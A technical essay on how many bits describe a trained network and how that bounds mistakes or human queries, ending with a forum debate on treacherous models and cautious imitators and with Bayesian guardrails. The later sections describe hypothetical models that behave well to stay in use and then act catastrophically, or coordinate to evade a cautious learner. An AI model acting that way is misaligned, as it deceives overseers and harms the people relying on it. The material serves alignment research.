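Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods need at most 4 bits per parameter and lose little performance. At 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter network takes up 2.8 × 10^10 bits, a quarter of its 16-bit size.

Storing a quantized network takes at least one bit per parameter, however little the network has learned. But an untrained network has a very short description, because a few lines of code and a random seed can recreate its billions of random weights. If the network is then trained on ten sentences, the code, the seed and those sentences still describe it completely. Methods that work only from the final weights can't use this shorter description.

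### Compressing the training

Prequential coding, which goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, describes a network through the data it learned from. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, and the sender transmits a text one token at a time. The network gives a probability to every possible next token. If the actual token had probability p, the sender can encode it in log2(1/p) bits. Both copies then train on that token in the same way, so they remain identical. At the end, the receiver has the whole text and a copy of the trained network.

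The cost of each token is the network's log loss on it, so the length of the message is the total loss during training, or the area under the loss curve. Some of these bits describe the network and the rest describe the text. To separate them, we can work out what the text would cost if the receiver already had the final network. Let P_i be the network after i tokens, and x_i the i-th of n tokens. Then

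bits learned ≈ Σ log2(1/P_(i−1)(x_i)) − Σ log2(1/P_n(x_i)).

The subtraction relies on a rule from information theory. Up to a small term, describing two things together takes as many bits as describing the first and then the second given the first. Suppose that five tokens take 10, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits during training, and that the final network would need 4 bits for each. The message has 30 bits, and 20 of them describe the text, so 10 are left for the network. On a graph, these 10 bits are the area between the loss curve and its final level.

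A high loss doesn't mean a network has learned much. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule. One rule produced patterns so simple that the loss quickly reached its final level. Another produced patterns that looked random, and the loss never fell. The networks learned few bits in both cases. They learned many more bits from a third rule, whose patterns were complex but partly predictable, and the loss kept falling as they trained.

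The formula gives only an estimate, because each of the two sums is an upper limit on a shortest code length, so their difference may be too small. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that one must also add the length of the learning algorithm. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a version of the excess loss, called the prequential regret, does limit the length of a description of the parameters. But the code in that proof depends on the training inputs, which a learner facing an adversary doesn't know in advance.

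The total loss also limits how many mistakes a network makes while it learns. Blier and Ollivier, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), applied prequential coding to MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 handwritten digits for training. The receiver already had the images, so the sender had to transmit only the labels. Retraining after every example would be too slow, so they retrained at intervals. The encoded labels came to 4,100 bits, compared with about 199,000 without a network, and the best network reached 99.5% accuracy on test images. As with Solomonoff's predictor, each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the total, so the networks guessed wrongly on at most 4,100 of the 60,000 digits while they were learning. This limit applies to real networks, but only for that sequence of images.

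### From a loss curve to bits

The loss of a language model follows a fairly regular curve. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use the standard formula for a network with N parameters after D tokens of training:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Only the last term changes as a given network sees more text. Added up over D tokens, it comes to about B × D^(1−β) / (1 − β). The final level accounts for B × D^(1−β) of this, which leaves

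bits learned ≈ β / (1 − β) × D × r, where r = B / D^β,

with the loss measured in bits. Here r is the amount by which more data could still reduce the loss per token. Finzi and Kapoor's group take β to be 0.37, which makes the first factor 0.59. Suppose that a network with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens and that r is then half a bit. It has learned about 0.59 × 20 billion × 0.5 = 5.9 billion bits, or six per parameter. Doubling the training data would multiply this by only 2^0.63, or about 1.55, because later tokens teach the network less.

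They also measured the area for the Pythia models, using checkpoints from the point at which each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is compute-optimal, meaning that it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The results fit

6 × 10^5 × √N bits.

For a billion parameters, the estimate is 1.9 × 10^10 bits, or 19 per parameter, which is more than the network takes up when each parameter is stored in 16 bits. The estimate is more useful for larger networks because it only doubles when the number of parameters quadruples. By this fit, it falls below 4 bits per parameter at about 22 billion parameters.

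Requential coding produces much shorter codes because it does not encode the exact training text. A student network generates candidate training examples from a random seed shared with the receiver. A teacher network trains on real text and selects which candidate the student learns from. The sender transmits only the index of the selected candidate, and the receiver regenerates the example and trains an identical student. If the teacher gives probability 1 to a continuation to which the student gives 1/4, sending the index takes about 2 bits plus a small overhead. If the two networks give the same probabilities, only the overhead remains.

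Qiu and colleagues obtained codes of about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models, including some with over a billion parameters. The number of bits per parameter fell as the models grew, and a larger network needed fewer bits in total than a smaller one to reach the same loss. Nobody can use the method to send a large network yet, because it searches through a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of bits in each choice. But one can calculate the length of the code without doing the search.

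The table compares these codes for compute-optimal networks. The last row assumes 1 bit per parameter, which probably overstates the code length for a network with 7 billion parameters.

| Code | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 1.6 × 10^10 | 1.12 × 10^11 |
| Excess loss, from the Pythia fit | 1.9 × 10^10 | 5.0 × 10^10 |
| 4-bit weights | 4 × 10^9 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
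| Requential code | 1 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^9 |

Even the shortest code for the larger network is about 270 times as long as the list of 26 million preference labels that Liu and colleagues used. A mistake bound also needs a description that is right on every input. This code describes the student rather than the teacher, and the two may answer some inputs differently even though they have similar losses on ordinary text.

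Much shorter descriptions may exist if the learner has unlimited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself. The game rules and training algorithm are short, and rerunning the training would recreate megabytes of weights. Finzi and Qiu's group exclude such descriptions when they take too long to run, because they want to measure what a realistic observer can learn. An ideal weighted vote has no time limit, so it could use them. But for a language model, the program would also need the training text or a short way to generate it.

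### What the generalization bounds assume

Many of these measurements come from research on generalization bounds, which limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. These bounds use the same prior weight of 2^-L for a network with an L-bit code. In the simplest case, with n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

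With a 1,000-bit code, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the true error rate is at most 6 percentage points above the training error rate.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into weight changes. Their bounds treated each document as one example, which required compression by a factor of more than 100, and Finzi and colleagues note that this severely harmed the models' performance. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues instead treated each token as an example, which allowed useful bounds with longer codes. Finzi and colleagues improved this type of bound and applied it to Pythia models at 4 bits per parameter.

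The document bounds assume that new documents are independent draws from the same distribution as the training documents. The token bounds cover only new draws of each next token, given the same preceding text as in training. Both limit an average, so neither covers inputs that an adversary chooses.

### Describing only the change

Most of the bits in a language model presumably describe language and facts that people don't need to teach again through corrections. If the learner already has a pretrained network, its code can refer to that network, and the mistake bound is the number of bits needed to describe the change that produces the intended behaviour. Hutter similarly suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the data.

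Prequential coding can also start from pretrained weights (*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, 2026). The total code length of the new labels is then an upper bound on how much information the network has absorbed from them. Fine-tuning data often takes far fewer bits to store than the change it makes to the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. Storing a change to every parameter at 1 bit each would take 3 × 10^9 bits, but the paper's largest fine-tuning dataset has only 3 × 10^7 bits.

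Human feedback can be shorter still. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with roughly 900 human comparisons between short clips of its behaviour. If each comparison has two possible answers, people supplied at most about 900 bits. They judged only a small share of the robot's attempts.

LoRA, which Tan and colleagues used in their memorization tests, also changes the weights themselves, by adding the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the smallest such update has 8,192 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reported that updates of this minimum width can match full fine-tuning. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, such an update still contains about 3 million numbers, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each.

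Older research suggests that this is far more than necessary. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable values that training needs to reach a good solution, when a fixed random projection spreads those values over all the weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta argued in 2020 that pretrained language models have a low intrinsic dimension on many tasks, and that this explains why fine-tuning works so well.

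### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this idea much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, finds the two most important directions in each weight matrix and changes only how the matrix combines them. A few trained numbers, multiplied by fixed random matrices, determine the change. Layers share these numbers, so 13 numbers can alter weights throughout the network.

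The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. It was trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level maths problems, using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for correct answers. With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total, the model solved 91% of the test problems.

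It is unclear how large an improvement this was. The text of the paper gives the untrained model a score of 76%, but a table of results lists the same model at 88.2%. The gain was therefore either 15 points or about 3. A second experiment, with harder training problems and six benchmarks including GSM8K, shows a clearer effect:

| Trained parameters | Bits at 16 per parameter | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
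|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion | 1.2 × 10^11 | 91.7% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 achieved 87%.

Such small updates worked much less well when the model learned by imitating written solutions. On GSM8K, this training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and that nothing in the training marks which ones those are. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit concerns only whether the answer is right.

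The model probably did not learn much mathematics from 208 bits. One explanation in the paper is that it already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well. They reached 85% with 500 parameters, or 8,000 bits. The description length therefore depends heavily on what the starting network has already learned.

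### How length grows with the required score

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws on a model's existing knowledge. In its original form, it holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use. Critics objected that "knowledge" and "abilities" had no clear definition, and that performance often keeps improving with more fine-tuning data.

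Vergara-Browne and Patil's group made the hypothesis measurable. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that achieves the score. The program may use the pretrained network, whose size is not counted. They looked for short programs containing a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small adapter. The length includes the script but not standard software libraries. The lengths they found are upper limits on the complexity, because nobody can prove that no shorter program exists.

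Some of the programs were very short. The pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems on their own. A 4,358-bit program, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised a smaller Olmo model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

Raising Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score by the last 6 points, to 78.4%, took a program 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits. Much longer programs did not improve the score substantially. For SmolLM3, the score stopped rising only at 5 × 10^10 bits, roughly the size of the whole network at 16 bits per parameter. A mistake bound requires a program that is correct on every input. The measurements show how many bits are enough for 72% or 78%, but give no length for 100%.

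After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought little benefit. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training had put the necessary information into the network, where it no longer counted towards the length of the program. The post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and for the test of instruction following, which may explain part of the effect.

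Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe models as "adapted" to a task, to avoid confusion with alignment in the AI safety sense. Of their tests, the closest to that sense is instruction following, where code can check whether the output meets requirements such as a word limit. On this test, all the models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10^7 bits. No comparable measurement exists for how well a model behaves as people intend in general. Such a measurement would need a scoring rule for every situation.

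### From 208 bits to 208 mistakes

TinyLoRA with 13 parameters of 16 bits each can turn the starting network into at most 2^208 different networks. If one of these always gave the correct answer, a majority vote over those that had not yet made a mistake would make at most 208 mistakes. If all 7.6 billion parameters of the starting network could vary, the bound would be about 122 billion. A bound of 208 would be useful in many applications, but it holds only under conditions that the experiment did not establish.

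One of the 2^208 networks would have to be right on every input, but the best one that Morris and Mireshghallah's group found for GSM8K still failed on 9% of the test problems. When no hypothesis is perfect, the learner can use the error-tolerant vote from Daniely and colleagues' proof, which makes at most 3(E + 208) mistakes if the best hypothesis makes E. If the best network fails on 9% of a million problems, E is 90,000 and the bound is about 271,000, of which only 624 comes from the length of the update.

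A benchmark average also doesn't measure how the model responds to inputs outside the benchmark. All the tests in the experiment were maths problems, and Morris and Mireshghallah's group warn that their findings may not extend to other fields, such as science or creative writing. An update that does well in maths might change how the model responds to a request for medical advice, and the scores would not show it. The mistake bound would apply to the intended behaviour as a whole only if one setting of the 13 numbers gave the right response in all such cases, including those an adversary picks.

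Real training also makes many more mistakes than a majority vote. On GSM8K, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Even if it had been 91% accurate from the start, about 8,100 attempts would have been wrong. To do better, the vote would have to run every surviving network on each problem, starting with 2^208, or about 4 × 10^62, networks.

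Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the best performance. Morris and Mireshghallah's group expect that a handful of trained parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of parameters. The storage bound bN, by contrast, grows with the network. If the trend in trained parameters also holds for the behaviour that people want from an AI system, an ideal learner could need fewer corrections as models get larger.

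Unwanted behaviour may have an equally short description. A vote over the 2^208 updates gives each the same weight, whether it makes the model better at arithmetic or more willing to deceive its users. If the code allows descriptions of different lengths, a harmful behaviour with a shorter description than the intended one would start with more weight, as a shortcut does. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely, suggest this possibility is realistic. Vergara-Browne and Patil's group propose using task complexity to measure how much a published network shortens the program for an unsafe task. A large reduction would mean that someone with the weights needs to add very little to obtain the unsafe behaviour.

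## Does the logarithm survive when no mistake is allowed?

All the bounds so far allow the learner to make a mistake and continue. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful.

A learner with many hypotheses can still guarantee zero mistakes if it may say "I don't know" and get the correct answer from a person before it acts. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) asks for this kind of predictor in high-stakes uses, one that either predicts reliably or indicates that it might not. Each request for an answer is a query, and the goal becomes limiting the number of queries instead of the number of mistakes.

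### Asking whenever hypotheses disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a protocol for learners that are allowed no mistakes. An adversary still chooses the inputs, and the target is still in the hypothesis class. In each round the learner either answers or makes a query, and the run fails if any answer is wrong.

Their enumeration algorithm keeps the version space and works out what every surviving hypothesis would answer. If they all agree, the learner gives that answer, which must be right because the target is one of them. If any two disagree, the learner makes a query. At least one hypothesis then turns out to be wrong, so each query removes at least one. The target always stays, which gives

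queries ≤ |H| − 1.

The logarithm has gone, because a query guarantees the removal of only one hypothesis instead of half of them.

Suppose a bridge has one of 16 possible load limits, from 0 to 15 tonnes, and the learner must decide whether each lorry can cross. A lorry of 1 tonne arrives. Only a limit of 0 tonnes would forbid it, but that could be the true limit, so the learner asks and is told that the lorry can cross. Lorries of 2, 3 and so on up to 15 tonnes follow, and each answer rules out one more limit. After 15 queries, only the limit of 15 tonnes remains. A majority vote over the same 16 limits makes at most 4 mistakes, but one of them could collapse the bridge.

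Some classes need fewer queries. With the 16 possible functions on four inputs, each new input splits the surviving hypotheses evenly, so 4 queries are enough. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) shows that the bound of |H| − 1 is exact when every group of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one member disagrees with the rest. Load limits and singletons both meet this condition.

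A single threshold neuron with 40 yes-or-no inputs can compute a singleton, answering "yes" to exactly one of the 2^40 possible combinations, with weights of 1 and −1 and a suitable bias. If the target is one of these functions, one mistake is enough to identify it, but a learner that is allowed no mistakes can need more than a trillion queries.

For the network with 7 billion parameters, the general limit is 2^(1.12 × 10^11) − 1 queries. To guarantee at most 26 million queries from the size of the class alone, the class could have no more than about 2^24.6 functions, which is less than the number that two 16-bit parameters can encode. For the 2^208 small updates from the TinyLoRA experiment, the limit is still about 4 × 10^62 queries, whereas a majority vote makes at most 208 mistakes.

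A learner needs more queries when answers are random. Li and colleagues consider a learner that must estimate a coin's unknown probability of heads to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure. The learner needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) tosses, which is about 185 for an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, and about 18,400 for an error of 0.01 with the same chance of failure. If people sometimes choose differently in the same situation, one query is no longer enough to determine what they would do.

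The protocol also depends on realizability as much as halving does. If the target is not in the class, the surviving hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it without asking. The learner discovers the problem only if the answers to its queries eliminate every hypothesis.

### A few mistakes in exchange for fewer queries

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many queries a learner could save if it were allowed a few mistakes. With 2^20 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner counts how many hypotheses disagree with the majority answer on each input. If at least 1,024 disagree, it makes a query, which eliminates at least 1,024 hypotheses whichever answer is right. This can happen at most 1,024 times. If fewer disagree, the learner predicts with the majority. A mistake then leaves fewer than 1,024 hypotheses, and the learner can finish with fewer than 1,024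 further queries and no more mistakes. The total is at most 2,048 queries, and choosing the cut-off more carefully reduces it to about 1,450.

With k permitted mistakes, the same method needs at most

(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1)) queries.

The table gives the values for 2^20 hypotheses, using the enumeration algorithm for zero mistakes and majority voting for 20.

| Mistakes allowed | Queries at most |
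|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake saves over a million queries. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to try the floors in order. With two eggs, they can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors they skipped.

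For the 2^208 updates, permitting 12 mistakes reduces the limit from 4 × 10^62 queries to about 852,000, and permitting 25 reduces it to 6,656. But for the whole 7-billion-parameter network, the formula still gives about 5 × 10^42 queries even with a billion permitted mistakes.

Some classes have a better rate. A monotone disjunction answers "yes" if the input has at least one feature from a certain set, as a filter might flag any message that contains a banned word. For n possible features, Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that makes M mistakes, where M is at most n/2, and at most n − 2M queries. With 100 features, the mistakes and queries never total more than 100. If no mistakes are allowed, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n.

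### Christiano's example

In 2021, Michael Cohen posted *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* on an online forum for alignment research, and a long exchange followed about what avoiding every mistake would require. The inner alignment problem is that a process that selects models for accurate predictions may select one that pursues goals of its own. Such a model, which participants called treacherous, could predict well to stay in use, then make one false prediction when acting on it would do great harm. Cohen's proposed learner imitates a human demonstrator and asks the human for help whenever plausible models of that human disagree.

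Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case. There are N hypotheses about the human, one of them correct, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, the same catastrophic action is best according to all N − 1 wrong hypotheses. On each of the others, the right action is best according to every hypothesis except one wrong one. The learner doesn't know which decision is dangerous.

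On every decision, then, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the correct one. A majority vote makes only that one mistake, but it is the catastrophe. To avoid it, the learner has to query on almost every decision. With 1,000 hypotheses of equal prior weight, it may need 999 queries. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the correct hypothesis, while the limit on mistakes is log2(1/w).

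Christiano guessed that the correct model of the human has a prior weight w below 2^(-10^14). The base-2 logarithm of 1/w would then be at least 100 trillion, and the number of queries could be 2 raised to that power.

Cohen accepted the example and said that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought it implausible for most of the learning process. If a learner's first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he expected at least half of the models with more weight than the correct model to have predicted something else. While that continues, each observation removes a large share of the wrong models, and progress is logarithmic. Eventually, only models capable of predicting correctly would be left. The correct model's share of belief would then depend on its weight relative to the treacherous models, and would be far larger than 2^(-10^14).

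Christiano agreed that progress would be logarithmic for a while. But he objected that the theorem doesn't cover this phase, so the safety argument would depend on a step that nobody had proved. Cohen conceded that the step might be hard to formalize except as an extra assumption.

### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that separates the two kinds of wrong hypothesis. In her simplified setting there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis is deterministic. She makes four assumptions about safety:

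- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, a known number. The learner discards everything below δ at the start.
- The harmful hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, also known.
- A predictor that uses any part of the prior without harmful hypotheses is safe.
- Asking the human instead of acting never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

In each round, let p0 be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that choose 0, and p1 the total for those that choose 1. The learner outputs 0 if p0 > p1 + ε or if p1 = 0. It outputs 1 if p1 > p0 + ε or if p0 = 0. Otherwise it makes a query.

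If 0 leads by more than ε, the harmless hypotheses alone would have produced the same action, which is safe by the third assumption. If the lead is smaller than ε, harmful hypotheses might be deciding the vote, so the learner asks.

The limit on queries has two parts. At first the surviving weight is much larger than ε, so a lead of less than ε means a nearly even split. The human's answer removes about half of the weight, and after about log2(1/ε) queries the total has fallen to around ε. From then on a query may remove only one hypothesis. But each remaining hypothesis weighs at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them. The total number of queries is of the order of

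log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε = 2^-20 and δ = 2^-30, the first part is 20 queries and the second is 2^30 / 2^20 = 1,024, for a total of about 1,044. With the same prior, an ordinary weighted vote would make at most 30 mistakes. A learner that could rely only on the weight of the truth might need 2^30 queries, about a billion.

The bound is therefore still logarithmic for hypotheses that are merely wrong, but for harmful ones it is proportional to their total weight, ε, divided by the weight of the true hypothesis, δ. In Christiano's example, nearly all the weight is on harmful hypotheses. With N = 1,000, ε is 0.999, δ is 0.001, and ε/δ is 999, as before.

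Kosoy's learner can still make mistakes. If most harmless hypotheses are wrong about an input, the learner outputs their answer without asking, and only the third assumption makes this acceptable. Kosoy described an earlier version of that assumption as "cheating", because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy has a long description, even given a description of the demonstrator.

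Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of queries when the human is deterministic. If the human's choices are partly random, a harmful model could slightly change their probabilities, and he expected the second part to become ε²/δ². In the numerical example, 1,024 queries would become about a million.

### How much do the harmful hypotheses weigh?

The result now depends on the ratio ε/δ. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. If 1.2 billion users each answered one query a week, 2^100 queries would take about 2 × 10^19 years.

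He would not be surprised if, among models that take a trillion bits to describe, the intended model took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, and he saw no reason for the two lengths to match more closely unless a model's skills were very cleanly separated from its values. With models this long, the first part of Kosoy's formula is also large. If the truth has a weight of 2^(-10^12) and the ratio is 2^100, then log2(1/ε) is close to a trillion, although ordinary data might supply much of that information before the learner has to act.

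Cohen thought the difference was more likely to favour the intended model. A treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and then decide when to depart from it. The part that predicts the human could serve as a model on its own, and he expected it to be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the program. A short program can generate a much longer one and then run it, so the shortest description of the longer program may be the short program that produces it. Similarly, a treacherous model could contain a short description of a reasoner that works out how to predict humans. Cohen wanted to make that reasoning a separate model. Christiano answered that this was the hard part. If it worked, developers could just use the simplest model that fit the data, with no further solution needed. Cohen said that this was his main view,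 and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong.

Kosoy first argued that the ratio could be very large only if the harmful hypothesis explained the world unusually well, in which case it was probably true. She later withdrew this argument. A hypothesis in which someone simulates the world to mislead the learner can also explain why the learner finds itself at a point where an attack would benefit the attacker, which shortens the hypothesis's description. She proposed a prior that would remove this advantage. Christiano worried that any prior people wrote down would leave a gap for an attacker to exploit, while Kosoy expected most errors in a prior to affect the harmful and true hypotheses about equally.

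They also disagreed about how many queries a given ratio would require. Cohen pointed out that exposing a single harmful model with n times the weight of the truth takes one query, not n. Christiano answered that there would be many such models. If one is 100 bits shorter than the intended model, adding arbitrary bits to it produces about 2^100 variants that are at most as long as the intended model. Cohen agreed, but was unsure whether the padding would carry extra penalties.

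The variants would still have to err at different times to use up the queries. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same moments, because some decisions matter much more than others. A single query on one of those decisions removes every model that errs on it. If 1,024 harmful models chose among only 10 moments, 10 queries would expose them all. Spreading out would help the harmful models as a group, but a model that errs early to use up a query gains nothing for itself.

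Christiano's reply treats the situation as a contest between the learner and competent models. Suppose the learner is willing to make a billion queries and faces a billion such models. If it left one of the billion best opportunities for harm unguarded, some model should have taken it. The harm is therefore at least as great as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen objected that the models have to commit first, because the learner queries exactly when a plausible model disagrees with the others, so a model's attempt to use an opportunity causes the learner to guard it.

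Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment", thought harmful models might coordinate by all imitating the human until the true model had dropped out of consideration, then acting together. Cohen answered that the models never interact and that any model could benefit from the others' restraint without showing any itself. He added that a sufficiently cautious learner would keep the true model under consideration.

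These arguments concern an idealized prior over programs, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement of the ratio. Cohen's point about timing could greatly reduce the number of queries, but only if the harmful models make choices that are bad for them as a group, which a worst-case guarantee can't assume. The size of the gap matters more than any of these refinements, because a gap of 10 bits requires about a thousand queries, 25 bits requires 34 million, and 100 bits requires an infeasible number.

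### A cautious imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), the paper behind Cohen's post, deals with demonstrators whose choices are partly random. Its environment never resets, so the learner cannot start again after a disaster.

Their imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight, which is their weight given the evidence. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models it keeps gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

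Suppose one top model gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives it, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the models are each certain of a different action, these minimums are all zero and the imitator always asks, as in the enumeration algorithm.

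Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, |A| the number of actions, and θ the probability of a query in a given round. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all rounds, for ever, is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Queries may never stop, but they must become rarer, because otherwise the sum would be infinite. The true model also provably stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The designer therefore has to set α well below w, and the limit on queries grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so each extra bit in the demonstrator's description multiplies the limit by 16. With two actions, w = 2^-10 and α = w/100, the limit is about 5 × 10^19 queries. A weighted vote with the same prior makes at most 10 mistakes if the demonstrator is deterministic.

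The safety result compares the imitator with the demonstrator. Suppose a bad event would have probability p over t rounds if the demonstrator always acted. Write s for the limit on queries above, and let y = (t² × s / 27p)^(1/3). The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the top models is at most

t² × s / (27 × (ln(y / ln(1 + y)))³).

This requires an environment that responds the same way no matter who chose the action. The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With the settings above and a single round, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(-1,600,000), so it is vacuous for any event that a person might cause by accident. The bound is much more informative for actions the demonstrator would never take. The true model gives such an action a probability of zero, so the imitator can't choose it while that model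 is among the top ones.

The algorithm did far better in a toy example than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the agent, a class of about 19 bits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 rounds, it lost no clients and made an average of 487 queries, while the theorem's limit for these settings is about 2 × 10^50. But the example doesn't test the case that worried Christiano, because none of the models in this class behaves normally until a chosen moment and then departs from the agent.

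α is also hard to choose. One participant in the exchange imagined 10^10 models of equal weight, of which all but the true one plan to kill the demonstrator at the same moment. With α = 10^-4, the imitator keeps only 10^4 models, and the true one is probably not among them. The imitator then follows the plan without asking. Setting α below 10^-10 keeps every model, so the true model's disagreement triggers a query in time. A designer who doesn't know w can't be sure which case applies, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate w.

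It is unclear how a neural network could carry out this procedure. Christiano noted that training resembles a search for a single good hypothesis, and that running a very large number of hypotheses side by side would multiply the computation required. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to make the same errors, so the learner would be confident when it ought to ask. Cohen claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

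### Limiting the probability of harm

A related proposal lets another system choose the actions and uses the cautious set of models only to block dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of different models of the world, one of them correct. A majority vote among the models on whether an action is harmful may go against the correct one. The highest probability of harm that any model assigns can never be lower than the true probability, though it may be far too high.

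Their theorem applies this idea to the set of theories that pass the same α test as the imitator's models. Suppose we want the guarantee to hold with probability 95%. Then α must be less than 0.05 times the prior weight of the true theory. With that setting, in every round and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set.

A guardrail can reject any action for which the right-hand side exceeds some threshold. This doesn't require anyone to have observed a disaster, and the observations need not be independent. If they are independent, a simpler rule requires finding only one cautious theory, but it becomes valid only after some number of observations, and the theorem gives no way to determine when that happens.

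A low prior weight on the true theory now leads to refused actions. If that weight is 2^-30, α must be below 5 × 10^-11, so a single theory with a tiny share of belief can block an action that is harmless under all the others. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. One remedy they mention is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but this again requires human answers.

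They tested the guardrails on a game with 10 possible actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. A reward above a certain level made the game "explode" and ended the episode, representing situations where the user's aim conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds for each setting. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

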